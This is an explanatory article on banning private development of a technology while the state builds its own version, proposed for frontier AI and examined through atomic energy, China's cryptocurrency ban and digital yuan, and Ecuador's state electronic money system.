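# Banning private development while building a state version as a strategy for governing AI

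## What it means to ban private development and build a state version

In a ban-and-build strategy, a state forbids private parties to develop a technology while developing its own version. Britain did this with the telegraph in the nineteenth century, the United States with atomic energy after the Second World War, and China with digital money in the 2020s. Some researchers and commentators now want governments to do the same with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), which a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build today. No government had done so by December 2026.

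Atomic energy is the clearest example of the prohibition. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material (the fuel of bombs and reactors) and the related technical information. Because only the commission could own the fuel, a company could not lawfully run its own reactor.

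Building a state version can mean hiring others to do the work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, describes nine democracies banning the training of the most advanced models outside a joint project. The project would pay one or more companies to develop the AI, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as suggested candidates. Those companies would keep building, but neither they nor their competitors could do so on their own account.

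### Policies that resemble it

Five other arrangements share a feature or two with the strategy, and public debate often runs them together.

| Arrangement | May private firms develop the technology? | Does the state develop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban-and-build strategy | Only under contract to the state | Yes |
| Licensing | Yes, with a permit | Not necessarily |
| Public option | Yes | Yes, in competition with them |
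| Nationalisation with no ban on newcomers | New firms may | Yes, through the firms it has taken over |
| Government shareholding | Yes | No, but it owns part of the firms that do |
| Ban that binds the state too | No | No |

Under licensing, private development stays lawful for anyone who meets the conditions, but a regulator that refuses every application has effectively banned it. The American government briefly considered licences for the most powerful models in 2026, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. It then settled on a programme that expressly involves no federal licensing, CyberScoop reported.

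With a public option, the state has to attract users. A city that opens a swimming pool leaves the private ones open, so people can go elsewhere if the water is cold. A ban removes the private alternatives, at least for people who obey it, so the state no longer has to compete for those users.

Commentators most often call this strategy nationalisation, which means transferring private companies into state ownership. Ackerman called for it in October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that such a dangerous technology should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. But taking over today's companies would not by itself stop their researchers from resigning, raising money and starting new ones, so the state would also have to ban new private developers.

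The word "nationalisation" is also used for much milder policies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies it to a policy of taking government stakes in private companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies give five per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds. A five per cent shareholder does not run a company and cannot ban its rivals. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls, and argues that the important questions are who holds the models, who may release them and who has the final say. Growing state control over companies that remain privately owned is called soft nationalisation.

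Opponents of AI development tend to prefer the last row of the table. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a global halt on advanced AI, binding on governments as well as companies, with an American national project that races to build it. It rates the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low in both cases, but rates the risks of war and of humans losing control of the AI as low under the halt and high under the national project. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the ratings show that the disagreement is far more about exempting the state than about banning everyone else.

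### What an AI ban would cover

The proposals usually aim to ban private development only of "frontier AI", a term with no settled meaning. A ban on all private AI would also cover chess programs and spam filters. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several rival definitions of frontier AI. Some are based on capability relative to the best existing models, some add a capacity to endanger public safety, and some use the amount of computing that went into training. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) use "particularly capable general-purpose AI" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A relative definition follows the technology automatically, but a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a few years, and legislators must decide whether private parties may build it then.

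Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, offers a clearer threshold for a ban because officials can count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 of these operations.

A government could also enforce the ban by controlling compute. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities for national defence. If the president directed the necessary chips and data centres to a government project, nobody else might have enough to train a frontier model. That would amount to a ban without a law against private AI or the nationalisation of any company. Whether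 the Act allows this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its users' input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

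Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Forethought's draft treaty has a stricter definition, under which AGI must do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. A system could meet the first definition while still being too expensive to replace anyone.

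Superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond the best human minds in nearly every field (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In September 2026, however, an executive order directed US federal departments to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so an American official who uses the word may mean an ordinary chatbot. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

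### Why some people want it for AI, and what worries others

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. For AI, three arguments are most relevant to excluding private developers.

Companies that fear being overtaken have a motive to neglect safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would probably ease that pressure among Western developers, but leaves open how it would affect the race with China. A sole developer could also pause for a few months when its systems were improving fastest, with less risk of being overtaken.

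Security is one argument for a state project, because a model's weights are a file that spies can steal. Hastings-Woodhouse cites earlier RAND research which found that a company may be unable to protect its weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Having a single project would also mean fewer security systems to defend.

Another argument concerns legitimacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced AI may change society so deeply that it requires democratic consent, which a company making decisions on behalf of humanity does not have. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise calls for several governments to lead the first AGI project together.

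A state can enforce a ban only on people it can reach. Developers may move abroad or may already be there, and copies of older models will stay in circulation despite the ban. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a company can publish a secret model at any time, but that nobody can take it back afterwards.

The state may also develop AI badly. Forethought's treaty note lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks of an international project, which might fall behind its competitors or handle a dangerous system incompetently. The Cairo Review raises a similar doubt about China, where a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

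A successful project would put extraordinary power in one place. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and a small group might use the AI to seize control of the country. Because of this worry, Forethought's study of a single Western project tentatively concludes against centralisation, though it describes that conclusion as very uncertain.

### Evidence from money, atoms and telegraph wires

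No state has tried this strategy on frontier AI, so evidence about how it works has to come from other technologies. Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect analogue. Vermeer chose these four because influential people already wanted to borrow from the way governments had handled them, and because they differ from one another in useful ways.

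Of the four, nuclear technology and encryption are at opposite extremes in how easily a government can control them. Nuclear technology requires huge resources and materials that inspectors can find and count. Encryption consists mostly of knowledge and software, and in Vermeer's account the American government found it very hard to contain. AI resembles both, because training a model requires scarce chips in large buildings, but the trained model is a file that fits on a disk.

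Cryptocurrency, which Vermeer does not discuss, is mixed in the same way. Anyone can copy the software for free, but "mining" a currency such as Bitcoin (doing the calculations that secure its network, in return for new coins) takes racks of specialised machines and a lot of electricity. State bans on it are therefore a closer match for AI than the subject of money would suggest. But a coin is worth something only while other people accept it, so a ban that frightens off most users achieves much of its aim, whereas one hidden copy of a dangerous AI model can do harm even if everybody else obeys the law. The telegraph and the telephone provide a longer history than the recent cases, since Britain's monopoly lasted long enough for the technology to change while it was in force.

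Some of these cases include both a ban on private activity and a state version. Britain and the United States reserved a technology for the state and then ran it, and China has banned dealings in private cryptocurrency while its central bank issues a digital yuan. Ecuador and Nigeria also introduced state electronic money while restricting the private kind. Other cases include only one part of the strategy, or one part and some of the other. Several countries issued digital money without a lasting ban on private coins. In the 1990s the American government promoted its own encryption chip, the Clipper chip, and controlled exports of strong encryption, but it never outlawed rival products at home.

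The incomplete cases are included for comparison. If people ignore a state currency in countries that ban cryptocurrency, evasion of the ban might be the reason, but if they ignore it just as much where cryptocurrency is legal, the problem is probably the state's product.

### Four questions for every case

A nineteenth-century telegraph office and a digital wallet have little in common, but the same four questions apply to both.

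- Did the ban hold? A law on the statute book does not settle this. What counts is whether private parties stopped, how many of them, and for how long.
- Did the state version work? Building a thing and getting people to use it are separate achievements. A currency can function without a fault and still sit in empty wallets.
- Where did the forbidden activity go? It may die out, hide, move to another country, or turn into some close relative that the law forgot to mention. Vermeer cites evidence that American export limits on encryption lost domestic software firms business to foreign ones.
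- How did the arrangement end? A legislature may repeal it, a court may strike it down, or officials may quietly stop enforcing it. Some arrangements have not ended.

Vermeer defines a failure of governance as a bad outcome that results from a breach of the controls. Under this definition, a ban that everyone obeyed would not count as a failure even if the state's own project produced nothing useful, leaving the public with neither version.

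The answers also can't be tallied into a reliable success rate. Suppose that five countries had tried the full strategy and three had succeeded. Even if those five were a random sample of all possible attempts, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of success would run from about 15 per cent to about 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. The real cases are not a random sample, because historians write about the conspicuous ones. Some are not even independent of each other. Britain's control of the telephone grew out of its legal monopoly on the telegraph, so counting both would count one decision twice.

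Even a few cases can show the steps by which a ban weakens, and they can disprove sweeping claims. The American government's exclusive ownership of nuclear fuel lasted from 1946 to 1964. This example disproves the claim that no such ban can survive more than a few years, but it doesn't help us estimate how often one will.

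## China's cryptocurrency ban and the digital yuan

China is the largest economy to have banned nearly all cryptocurrency business while issuing its own digital currency through its central bank, the People's Bank of China.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can hold and send without a bank. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of a public ledger, the blockchain, which lists every payment. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, is the oldest and largest. Bitcoin miners race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to the ledger and earns new coins. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, so a country's share of world hashrate is its share of mining.

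### What China banned, from 2013 to 2026

The first restriction applied only to financial companies. In December 2013, after a steep rise in bitcoin's price, the People's Bank and four other agencies barred banks and payment firms from trading bitcoin or handling it for customers. They classed it as a virtual commodity and left the public free to buy it at their own risk. Chinese exchanges, the websites where people swapped yuan for coins, stayed open.

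In September 2017, seven Chinese agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling tokens it has just created, and ordered exchanges to stop converting between yuan and tokens. Mining remained legal, and for the next few years most of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China.

In May 2021 a financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Over the following weeks, provincial governments ordered mines to close and power companies to disconnect them. In September the People's Bank and nine other bodies issued a circular that the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes as prohibiting all cryptocurrency business inside the country. The circular also covered foreign exchanges that served Chinese residents over the internet, which some platforms expelled in 2017 had continued to do.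 Owning coins did not become a crime, but the agencies warned buyers that they would bear their own losses and that courts might treat their contracts as void.

By 2025 officials were more worried about stablecoins, privately issued tokens meant to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency. Most, including the two largest, USDT and USDC, are pegged to the US dollar. According to Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, the State Council was reportedly reviewing a plan for yuan stablecoins in August 2025, partly because officials disliked the dominance of dollar stablecoins. In November the People's Bank instead classed stablecoins as virtual currency, which brought them under the existing ban.

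A notice of 6 February 2026 replaced the 2021 circular. The law firm Reed Smith finds that it prohibits essentially the same activities. It also bars anyone from issuing a yuan stablecoin outside China without official approval and requires any surviving mining projects to shut down. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Chinese companies and the foreign firms they control also need approval to issue any virtual currency abroad. The notice is looser in one respect, since it lets companies, under supervision, sell tokens abroad that are backed by assets in China. The 2021 circular did not mention such tokens.

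Over these twelve years, regulators extended their restrictions from banks to exchanges, miners, foreign websites and finally overseas issuers. Several of these steps targeted businesses that earlier restrictions had not covered or had driven abroad.

### The exchanges closed and the large firms left

The bans worked well against companies with offices, staff and bank accounts in China. BTCC, Huobi and OKCoin, the three best-known Chinese exchanges, ended domestic trading within two months of the 2017 order. Huobi kept operating from abroad, but after the September 2021 circular it stopped accepting mainland customers and closed their existing accounts. Bitmain, the leading maker of mining machines, stopped shipping them to mainland addresses.

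In 2018 the People's Bank announced that the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading had fallen from over 90 per cent to under 1 per cent. Much of that fall came before the ban. Chinese exchanges had charged no trading fees, so speculators could buy and sell the same coins all day. Volumes collapsed when the exchanges introduced fees in January 2017.

Cryptocurrency use in China is still low for a country of its size. *Korea's $449 bil. crypto economy leads in East Asia* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates for the year to June 2026 by Chainalysis, an American blockchain-tracing company. China's cryptocurrency economy came to $176.3 billion (about $125 per person), compared with $228.3 billion in Japan ($1,900 per person) and $449.1 billion in South Korea ($8,700 per person). Incomes explain part of the gap, and South Koreans are unusually keen traders. But Japan has about fifteen times as much activity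 per person as China while being only two or three times as rich, so the ban has probably deterred a great many people.

### Mining came back

Mining should be easier to suppress than trading because the machines are hot and noisy, and their power use shows up in electricity bills. Most of the evidence on whether China suppressed mining comes from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance.

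Most miners join pools, which combine the guesses of many machines and divide the winnings. A pool can see each machine's internet address, which indicates a country. Cambridge obtains totals by country from a few pools and assumes that miners in other pools have the same geographic distribution. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New interactive Bitcoin mining map launched* (2020) names the first three participating pools as BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC. All three were Chinese, and together they had only about 30 per cent of world hashrate, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. The early figures may therefore overstate China's share. Miners can also appear to be in another country by routing their connection through it.

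CoinDesk reported that China had 65 per cent of world hashrate in the spring of 2020, about ten percentage points less than in September 2019. The Block found that the share kept falling until April 2021, the month before the crackdown, as North American investors built mines. The ban therefore sped up a decline that had already begun.

The estimate of China's share of world Bitcoin hashrate then dropped to zero for July and August 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which covers September 2021 to January 2022, describes a sudden rise in covert mining that made China a major centre again, with 21.11 per cent of world hashrate. The United States had taken first place with 37.84 per cent.

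The reported figure of zero for China's share of world mining was almost certainly wrong, because miners could not have built a fifth of the world's capacity in a few weeks. The Cambridge researchers suggested that many miners had never stopped, and that they had used foreign internet connections to hide their location during the crackdown, then grown less careful once it eased.

A more recent estimate from Hashrate Index, a mining data service quoted by Reuters in November 2025, put China's share at about 14 per cent at the end of October. Hashrate Index uses its own method, so the fall from 21 to 14 per cent may not be real. World hashrate grew roughly tenfold between the spring of 2020 and the autumn of 2025. If both estimates are about right, miners in China were making around twice as many guesses per second in 2025, under a total ban, as when mining was legal. Their electricity use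 may not have grown, because newer machines are far more efficient.

This is the part of the Chinese case most relevant to a ban on training frontier AI. The government had wide surveillance powers and controlled the electricity grid, yet it shut down the largest mining sites and failed to eliminate the rest. But mining is easier to hide than AI training. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can spread a thousand of them across small sites, whereas the chips that train a frontier model must constantly exchange data over fast connections.

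### Trading moved into private wallets

People in China have also kept using stablecoins. Chainalysis estimated in October 2026 that mainland wallets moved $104.1 billion in stablecoins in the year to June 2026 through peer-to-peer transfers, which pass directly between users' wallets without an exchange or bank. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports from the Chainalysis data that there were 18.1 million transfers, or about $5,750 each. The wallets together held only $3.1 billion on average, so each dollar changed hands more than thirty times in the year on average, and people seem to be using the coins to move money rather than save it.

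The $104.1 billion is also 59 per cent of Chainalysis's $176.3 billion estimate for all Chinese cryptocurrency activity. Much of the remaining $72 billion presumably went through exchanges and similar services, none of which can legally serve mainland customers.

These numbers are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. A blockchain shows which wallet paid which, but not who owns the wallets or where the owners live. Chainalysis infers the owners and their locations using machine learning and human investigators. The company declined to give Reuters details of its methodology for an earlier study of Chinese money laundering, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A transfer between two wallets owned by the same person may also look like a payment between two people. Chainalysis reports that the number of mainland wallets sending stablecoins this way grew 43-fold between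 early 2024 and mid-2026, but some of that growth could come from the company getting better at recognising Chinese wallets.

Independent estimates are rare. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Reuter (2025) estimated stablecoin flows in Asia and the Pacific at $519 billion and compared the results with Chainalysis's data, but a regional total does not show how much of the money was Chinese.

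People who trade in the market provide better evidence that it exists. *Walking the Tightrope* (Lai, Lin and Ding, 2025) draws on interviews with 43 people and 536 court decisions to explain how Chinese stablecoin dealers do business with little legal protection. A cheated buyer can hardly go to the police, so dealers rely partly on platforms that hold the coins in escrow until the buyer has paid, and on ratings that penalize anyone who cheats. These arrangements replace some of the services that a lawful exchange would provide.

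Chinese authorities charged 3,032 people with money laundering involving cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Wealth Professional's *Crypto laundering networks quietly move 20% of dirty digital money*. The article cites Chainalysis as saying that they concentrate on threats to financial stability and to capital controls, the rules that limit how much money people may take out of China. An individual may normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year, but people can evade that limit by buying dollar stablecoins from a dealer and sending them abroad. Even this selective enforcement therefore leaves a gap in one of the controls that matter most to Beijing.

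Some of the business has gone to Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own financial laws and licenses cryptocurrency firms. Chainalysis estimates a net inflow of $17.4 billion through those firms by mid-2026. These firms must verify their customers' identities. On the mainland, the ban eliminated the firms that could have done this, and International Business Times points out that foreign companies paid in stablecoins by Chinese customers now have to verify those customers themselves.

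### How the digital yuan works

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that a central bank issues. The balance in a bank account is a commercial bank's promise to pay its customer. A CBDC, like a banknote, is a promise by the central bank, so it doesn't depend on any commercial bank staying solvent. The People's Bank of China began research on one in 2014 and started pilots in late 2019, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). In an early trial, Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 digital yuan each to spend in local shops.

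Under the two-tier system, the People's Bank issues digital yuan to ten commercial banks, which open wallets for the public and process payments. This spared the central bank from serving hundreds of millions of customers itself. The ten include WeBank and MYbank, according to Caixin's *Digital Yuan Overhaul Targets Mass Adoption, Cross-Border Use* (2026). WeBank belongs to Tencent, which runs WeChat Pay, and MYbank to Ant Group, which runs its rival Alipay.

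The digital yuan's original design gave commercial banks little reason to promote it. When a customer moved 1,000 yuan from a bank account to a digital wallet, the money became a debt of the central bank, and the commercial bank lost 1,000 yuan of funding it could have lent. The customer didn't benefit either, because the wallet paid no interest. Caixin reports widespread complaints that people had little reason to hold digital yuan except to receive a subsidy or a promotional offer.

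On 1 January 2026, the People's Bank made digital yuan held in a commercial bank's wallet a debt of that bank. The money now earns interest if the owner has registered under their real name. Deposit insurance covers it up to 500,000 yuan, and the bank can lend against it. Caixin's *China to Allow Interest on Digital Yuan in Major Overhaul* (2025) described the digital yuan after the change as similar to a deposit instead of a substitute for cash. China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026) reported that Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the People's Bank, said the change addressed commercial banks' concern about losing deposits.

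The state's product became more like the bank accounts people already had. The People's Bank still runs the central system and sets the rules, and the state owns the largest of the banks, but most digital yuan held in bank wallets no longer meets the usual definition of a central bank digital currency. Those wallets lost the one advantage no private competitor could match, a direct claim on the central bank, because that claim had discouraged the banks.

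### Who uses it

By the end of 2025, individuals had opened 230 million digital yuan wallets and companies another 19 million. Xinhua and China Daily report that users made 99.67 million payments worth 1.87 trillion yuan in September 2026. That is an average of about 18,800 yuan ($2,800) per payment. The number of payments had risen 12 per cent in a year and their total value 123 per cent, so the average payment had doubled. The table compares these figures with totals from Caixin and Xinhua for longer periods.

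| Period | Payments | Value in yuan | Average payment in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pilots to the end of 2025 | 3.57 billion | 19.5 trillion | 5,500 |
| January to September 2026 | About 730 million | About 11.5 trillion | About 16,000 |
| September 2025 (worked back from the growth rates) | 89 million | 0.84 trillion | 9,400 |
| September 2026 | 99.67 million | 1.87 trillion | 18,800 |

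The typical payment may be much smaller than the average of 18,800 yuan. If 99 per cent of September's payments had been for 100 yuan each, the other 1 per cent would have averaged about 1.9 million yuan. Some payments are far larger than that. By November 2025 mBridge, a system that several central banks built for payments between countries, had handled 4,047 payments worth 387.2 billion yuan, an average of about 96 million yuan each, with nearly all of the value in digital yuan. Officials have also promoted the currency for subsidies, migrant workers' wages and payments between companies and their suppliers. Most of the growth in value therefore probably comes from businesses and government bodies.

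The number of payments is the better guide to everyday use. Even if individuals made all of September's payments, there was fewer than one for every two personal wallets. Many of the 230 million wallets must be nearly or completely idle.

Alipay and WeChat Pay show the scale of everyday digital payments in China. The People's Bank recorded just over a trillion online payments through non-bank companies in 2021, and these two services handled most of them. The payments totalled about 355 trillion yuan, or roughly 350 yuan each, which is near the price of a week's groceries. The digital yuan's 100 million payments in September 2026 were little more than a thousandth of the average monthly number those companies processed in 2021, and their value was about 6 per cent of the monthly average.

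Regulators have disciplined Ant Group and Tencent, and in 2020 they stopped Ant from selling its shares to the public, but they never banned private payment apps. The digital yuan has therefore had to compete with Alipay and WeChat Pay, which almost everyone already used and which worked well. It has been a public option for everyday payments and has attracted few regular users. The cryptocurrency ban didn't help, because few people in China were using cryptocurrency for everyday purchases.

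The digital yuan's technology works, and large organisations send trillions of yuan through it, but it has not become the money that ordinary people choose.

### Whether the ban was meant to clear the way

In a 2013 notice on cryptocurrency, Chinese authorities cited the need to protect the public's property, prevent money laundering, keep the financial system stable and preserve the yuan's status as legal tender. In 2021 the agencies added concerns about gambling, fraud and pyramid schemes, and the country's economic planners complained that mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy. A popular account holds that Beijing banned cryptocurrency to get rid of competition for the digital yuan, but the official documents don't give this as a reason.

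Governments do not always disclose their real motives, but the dates fit the official reasons for the ban better than they fit a plan to protect the digital yuan. The first restrictions came before the People's Bank had begun its research, and the exchanges were closed two years before the first pilot. A government that wanted to protect its digital currency from competition would have started with Alipay and WeChat Pay. The mining ban did even less to protect the digital yuan, because mines do not compete with payment apps for customers.

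The motive for the 2021 crackdown is more ambiguous, because the digital yuan pilots were expanding rapidly at the time. Officials were certainly thinking about private competitors by then. In 2019, when Facebook announced plans for its Libra currency, a senior official at the People's Bank said that China would have to speed up work on its own digital currency. This suggests that the threat of private money was a reason to build the state version, but it doesn't show that China banned private money to help a state currency it had already planned.

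Competition is a much better explanation for the rules on yuan stablecoins. A yuan stablecoin would do much the same job as the digital yuan, particularly in payments abroad, where the People's Bank is trying to expand. Its new cross-border service signed up its first 26 direct participants in June 2026. The regulators wrote in the February notice that stablecoins tied to official currencies "effectively perform some of the functions of fiat currencies in circulation" (fiat currency is ordinary money issued by a state). They had already intervened in Hong Kong. *China's reaction to the crypto frenzy*, published by the International Bar Association, mentions a suspension of applications for stablecoin licences there. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ant Group and the retailer JD.com had paused their stablecoin plans in Hong Kong after officials in Beijing objected to private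 companies issuing money.

Even so, Beijing had considered allowing yuan stablecoins only months before the notice, which leaves it free to approve one. Since 2013, the government has consistently wanted to control who issues money and how money leaves the country. The ban and the digital yuan both serve that aim, and both remained in place in December 2026.

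## State electronic money in Ecuador and Nigeria

China has kept both its cryptocurrency ban and its digital yuan, but Ecuador and Nigeria each tried a smaller version of this combination and dropped part of it within four years. Ecuador closed its state electronic money system and let private firms offer electronic money. Nigeria kept its state currency, the eNaira, but withdrew an order that had cut cryptocurrency firms off from the banks.

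### What Ecuador reserved for its central bank

Ecuador has used the US dollar since 2000, when it gave up its own currency, the sucre, in a crisis during which the government froze bank deposits. Its central bank, the Banco Central del Ecuador, cannot print dollars and has to buy notes from abroad with its reserves, so heavy use of cash is expensive for it. Arauz, Garratt and Ramos, in a post for Duke University, cite an estimate that Ecuadorians made 82 per cent of their retail payments in cash. When dollars ran short after 2008, the central bank looked for ways to need fewer notes, such as having people pay each other by phone.

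In 2010 Ecuador's largest bank and the country's main mobile operator launched a phone payment scheme called Mony. Espinosa Goded (2016), writing for the Instituto de Economía de la USFQ in Quito, says the authorities feared a private monopoly and responded by creating a public one. The central bank launched its own system in 2012. After the banks objected, it limited the service to transfers between existing bank accounts. The government revived the original plan in February 2014, and in September the legislature wrote it into a new monetary code.

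Under Articles 94 and 101 of the *Código Orgánico Monetario y Financiero*, only the central bank could issue electronic money, which it had to back with liquid assets. Article 98 prohibited anyone from circulating or accepting money that the monetary board had not authorised, and offenders faced criminal penalties and confiscation. Banks could still offer cards and transfers, but neither they nor phone companies could issue mobile money of the kind a mobile operator had launched with great success in Kenya.

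Foreign news sites reported that Ecuador had banned Bitcoin to make way for its own digital currency. Nelms, an anthropologist writing in King's Review, points out that the legal code never mentions Bitcoin and that some English-language reports inserted the word "cryptocurrency" into their quotations from Article 98. *So far, Central Bank Digital Currencies have failed* (Dowd, 2024) still repeats the report of a ban.

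The central bank's interpretation was narrower. According to Ecuador Times, the bank said people could buy and sell cryptocurrency online but that Bitcoin was not an authorised means of payment. Even the restriction on payments had little force. Primicias' *El mercado de bitcoins mueve USD 400 millones al año en Ecuador* (2021) found that some shops and service providers accepted bitcoin. By January 2024 a company was running Bitcoin cash machines in Quito and Cuenca, and the central bank said it had no power to punish the operator, according to Primicias' *Cajeros de bitcoin operan en Quito y Cuenca* (2024).

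The ban on private phone money held much better than the ban on Bitcoin. Unlike Bitcoin, a phone-money scheme needs a bank or a mobile operator, and those companies could lose their licences for breaking the ban.

### Money on an ordinary mobile phone

Ecuador's state system was called Dinero Electrónico, "electronic money". To open an account, a user dialled a short code on any mobile phone, entered a national identity number and answered security questions. The service ran on the text menus that phone companies use for tasks such as checking prepaid credit, so it worked without a smartphone or an internet connection.

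The user then took cash to a shop, cooperative or bank branch that had signed up as an agent, and the agent credited the account. The user could also turn the balance back into cash. The balance was a claim on the central bank, which makes Dinero Electrónico an early CBDC, though an unusual one because it was in US dollars. Payments between accounts arrived immediately and cost from a few cents for small sums to at most 20 cents for thousands of dollars. An ordinary transfer between banks could cost 45 cents and take a day or two.

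Ecuadorians could open accounts from December 2014 and make payments from February 2015.

### Few people used it

The central bank hoped for 500,000 accounts in the first year. The counts below come from Nelms, Espinosa Goded, the newspaper El Comercio (2017) and Gerard (2020), whose blog post *Sistema de Dinero Electrónico (2014–2018)* collects figures from the Ecuadorian press.

| Date | Accounts |
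|---|---|
| Around August 2015 | 46,000 |
| April 2016 | 53,000 |
| September 2016 | 202,000 |
| August 2017 | Almost 360,000 |
| End of 2017 | 402,515 |

Published user counts for Ecuador's system conflict. Gerard gives only 5,000 users for the end of 2015, which is inconsistent with the counts before and after it and may refer to active users. Arauz, Garratt and Ramos put the peak at 500,000 users. But El Comercio (2018) counted about 406,000 accounts in February 2018, after the central bank had stopped opening new ones, so the peak was probably closer to 400,000.

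Arauz, Garratt and Ramos report that 71 per cent of these accounts had never been used by December 2017, and that people had paid for goods or services, including public services, from only 10 per cent, or about 40,000 accounts in a country of 17 million people. In total, the system handled 5.1 million transactions worth $62 million, or about $12 each. The accounts that people did use averaged roughly 44 transactions in up to three years, so the technology evidently worked for the minority who wanted it.

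CuencaHighLife's *Digital money system to go private in 2018* (2017) reports that Ecuador's central bank had forecast 3.5 million users of its electronic money for 2017, ten times as many as the system had that August.

To attract users, Ecuador's government began in 2016 to refund two percentage points of value added tax on purchases made with electronic money. Payments increased, but mostly because existing users made more of them. The refunds were slow to arrive. According to Espinosa Goded, the authorities had paid at least some refunds to 51,000 of the 109,000 account holders by mid-July 2016. Only about 30,000 businesses, fewer than 4 per cent of the total, accepted electronic money.

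The state barely used the system for its own payroll. The government announced that public employees could take part of their salaries in electronic money, but public institutions never set up a standard procedure for it. In 2017 only 490 employees, about one in a thousand, were paid this way.

### The banks' opposition and the closure

Ecuador's banks had a commercial reason to dislike Dinero Electrónico. Its accounts at the central bank competed with their deposits, and its low charges let it compete with their credit cards, which cost shops between 4.5 and 10 per cent of each sale.

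Critics also argued that the electronic money was unsafe. The law required the central bank to back it with liquid assets, but a board of four ministers and a representative of the president set the detailed rules and could change those rules at any time. Critics feared that the government would issue more electronic dollars than it had real ones, and so bring back a national currency by stealth. Espinosa Goded pointed out that President Rafael Correa had once written a plan for leaving the dollar, which began with a new currency worth exactly one dollar. In June 2015 the head of the private banks' association said on television that he would not open an account because he did not trust the system.

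The fear turned out to be unfounded, though people deciding whether to open an account in 2015 could not have known that. Arauz, Garratt and Ramos report that the central bank always held enough banknotes to cover users' likely withdrawals, and Gerard found no sign that it created unbacked money.

In May 2016 the government partly relented and allowed banks and cooperatives to offer electronic money, provided that they used the central bank's platform (Ecuador Times, 2016). Ten private banks had joined by the end of the year.

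Lenín Moreno succeeded Correa in May 2017 and wanted better relations with business. On 29 August he met the bankers at the presidential palace and confirmed that the central bank would hand its electronic money service over to them. Antonio Acosta, the chairman of Banco Pichincha, asked that the clause reserving electronic money for the central bank be turned into "exactly the opposite". Verónica Artola, the central bank's general manager, replied that the banks would not get a monopoly either.

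The law ending the state system took effect on 29 December 2017. Banco Central del Ecuador's *A la ciudadanía* (2018), a notice to users, set 31 March 2018 as the last day for payments and 16 April as the deadline for closing accounts. Until then people could spend their balances, move them to a bank or withdraw them in cash. The code now allows banks, cooperatives and other licensed firms to run electronic payment services, as Junta de Política y Regulación Monetaria's *Resolución JPRM-2023-014-M* (2023) sets out.

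### Why it failed

Lawrence White, an American economist who has long argued for privately issued money, saw the closure as a victory for competition. The Human Rights Foundation's *Ecuador CBDC Tracker* quotes his conclusion that a central bank struggles to launch new money "when the public prefers established forms". White also saw no reason to expect central banks to be good at retail payments, a commercial business that involves equipping thousands of shops, advertising and answering customers' complaints. Dowd, who draws on White's work, puts more weight on distrust, arguing that Ecuadorians trusted private banks more than the state after the government's earlier defaults.

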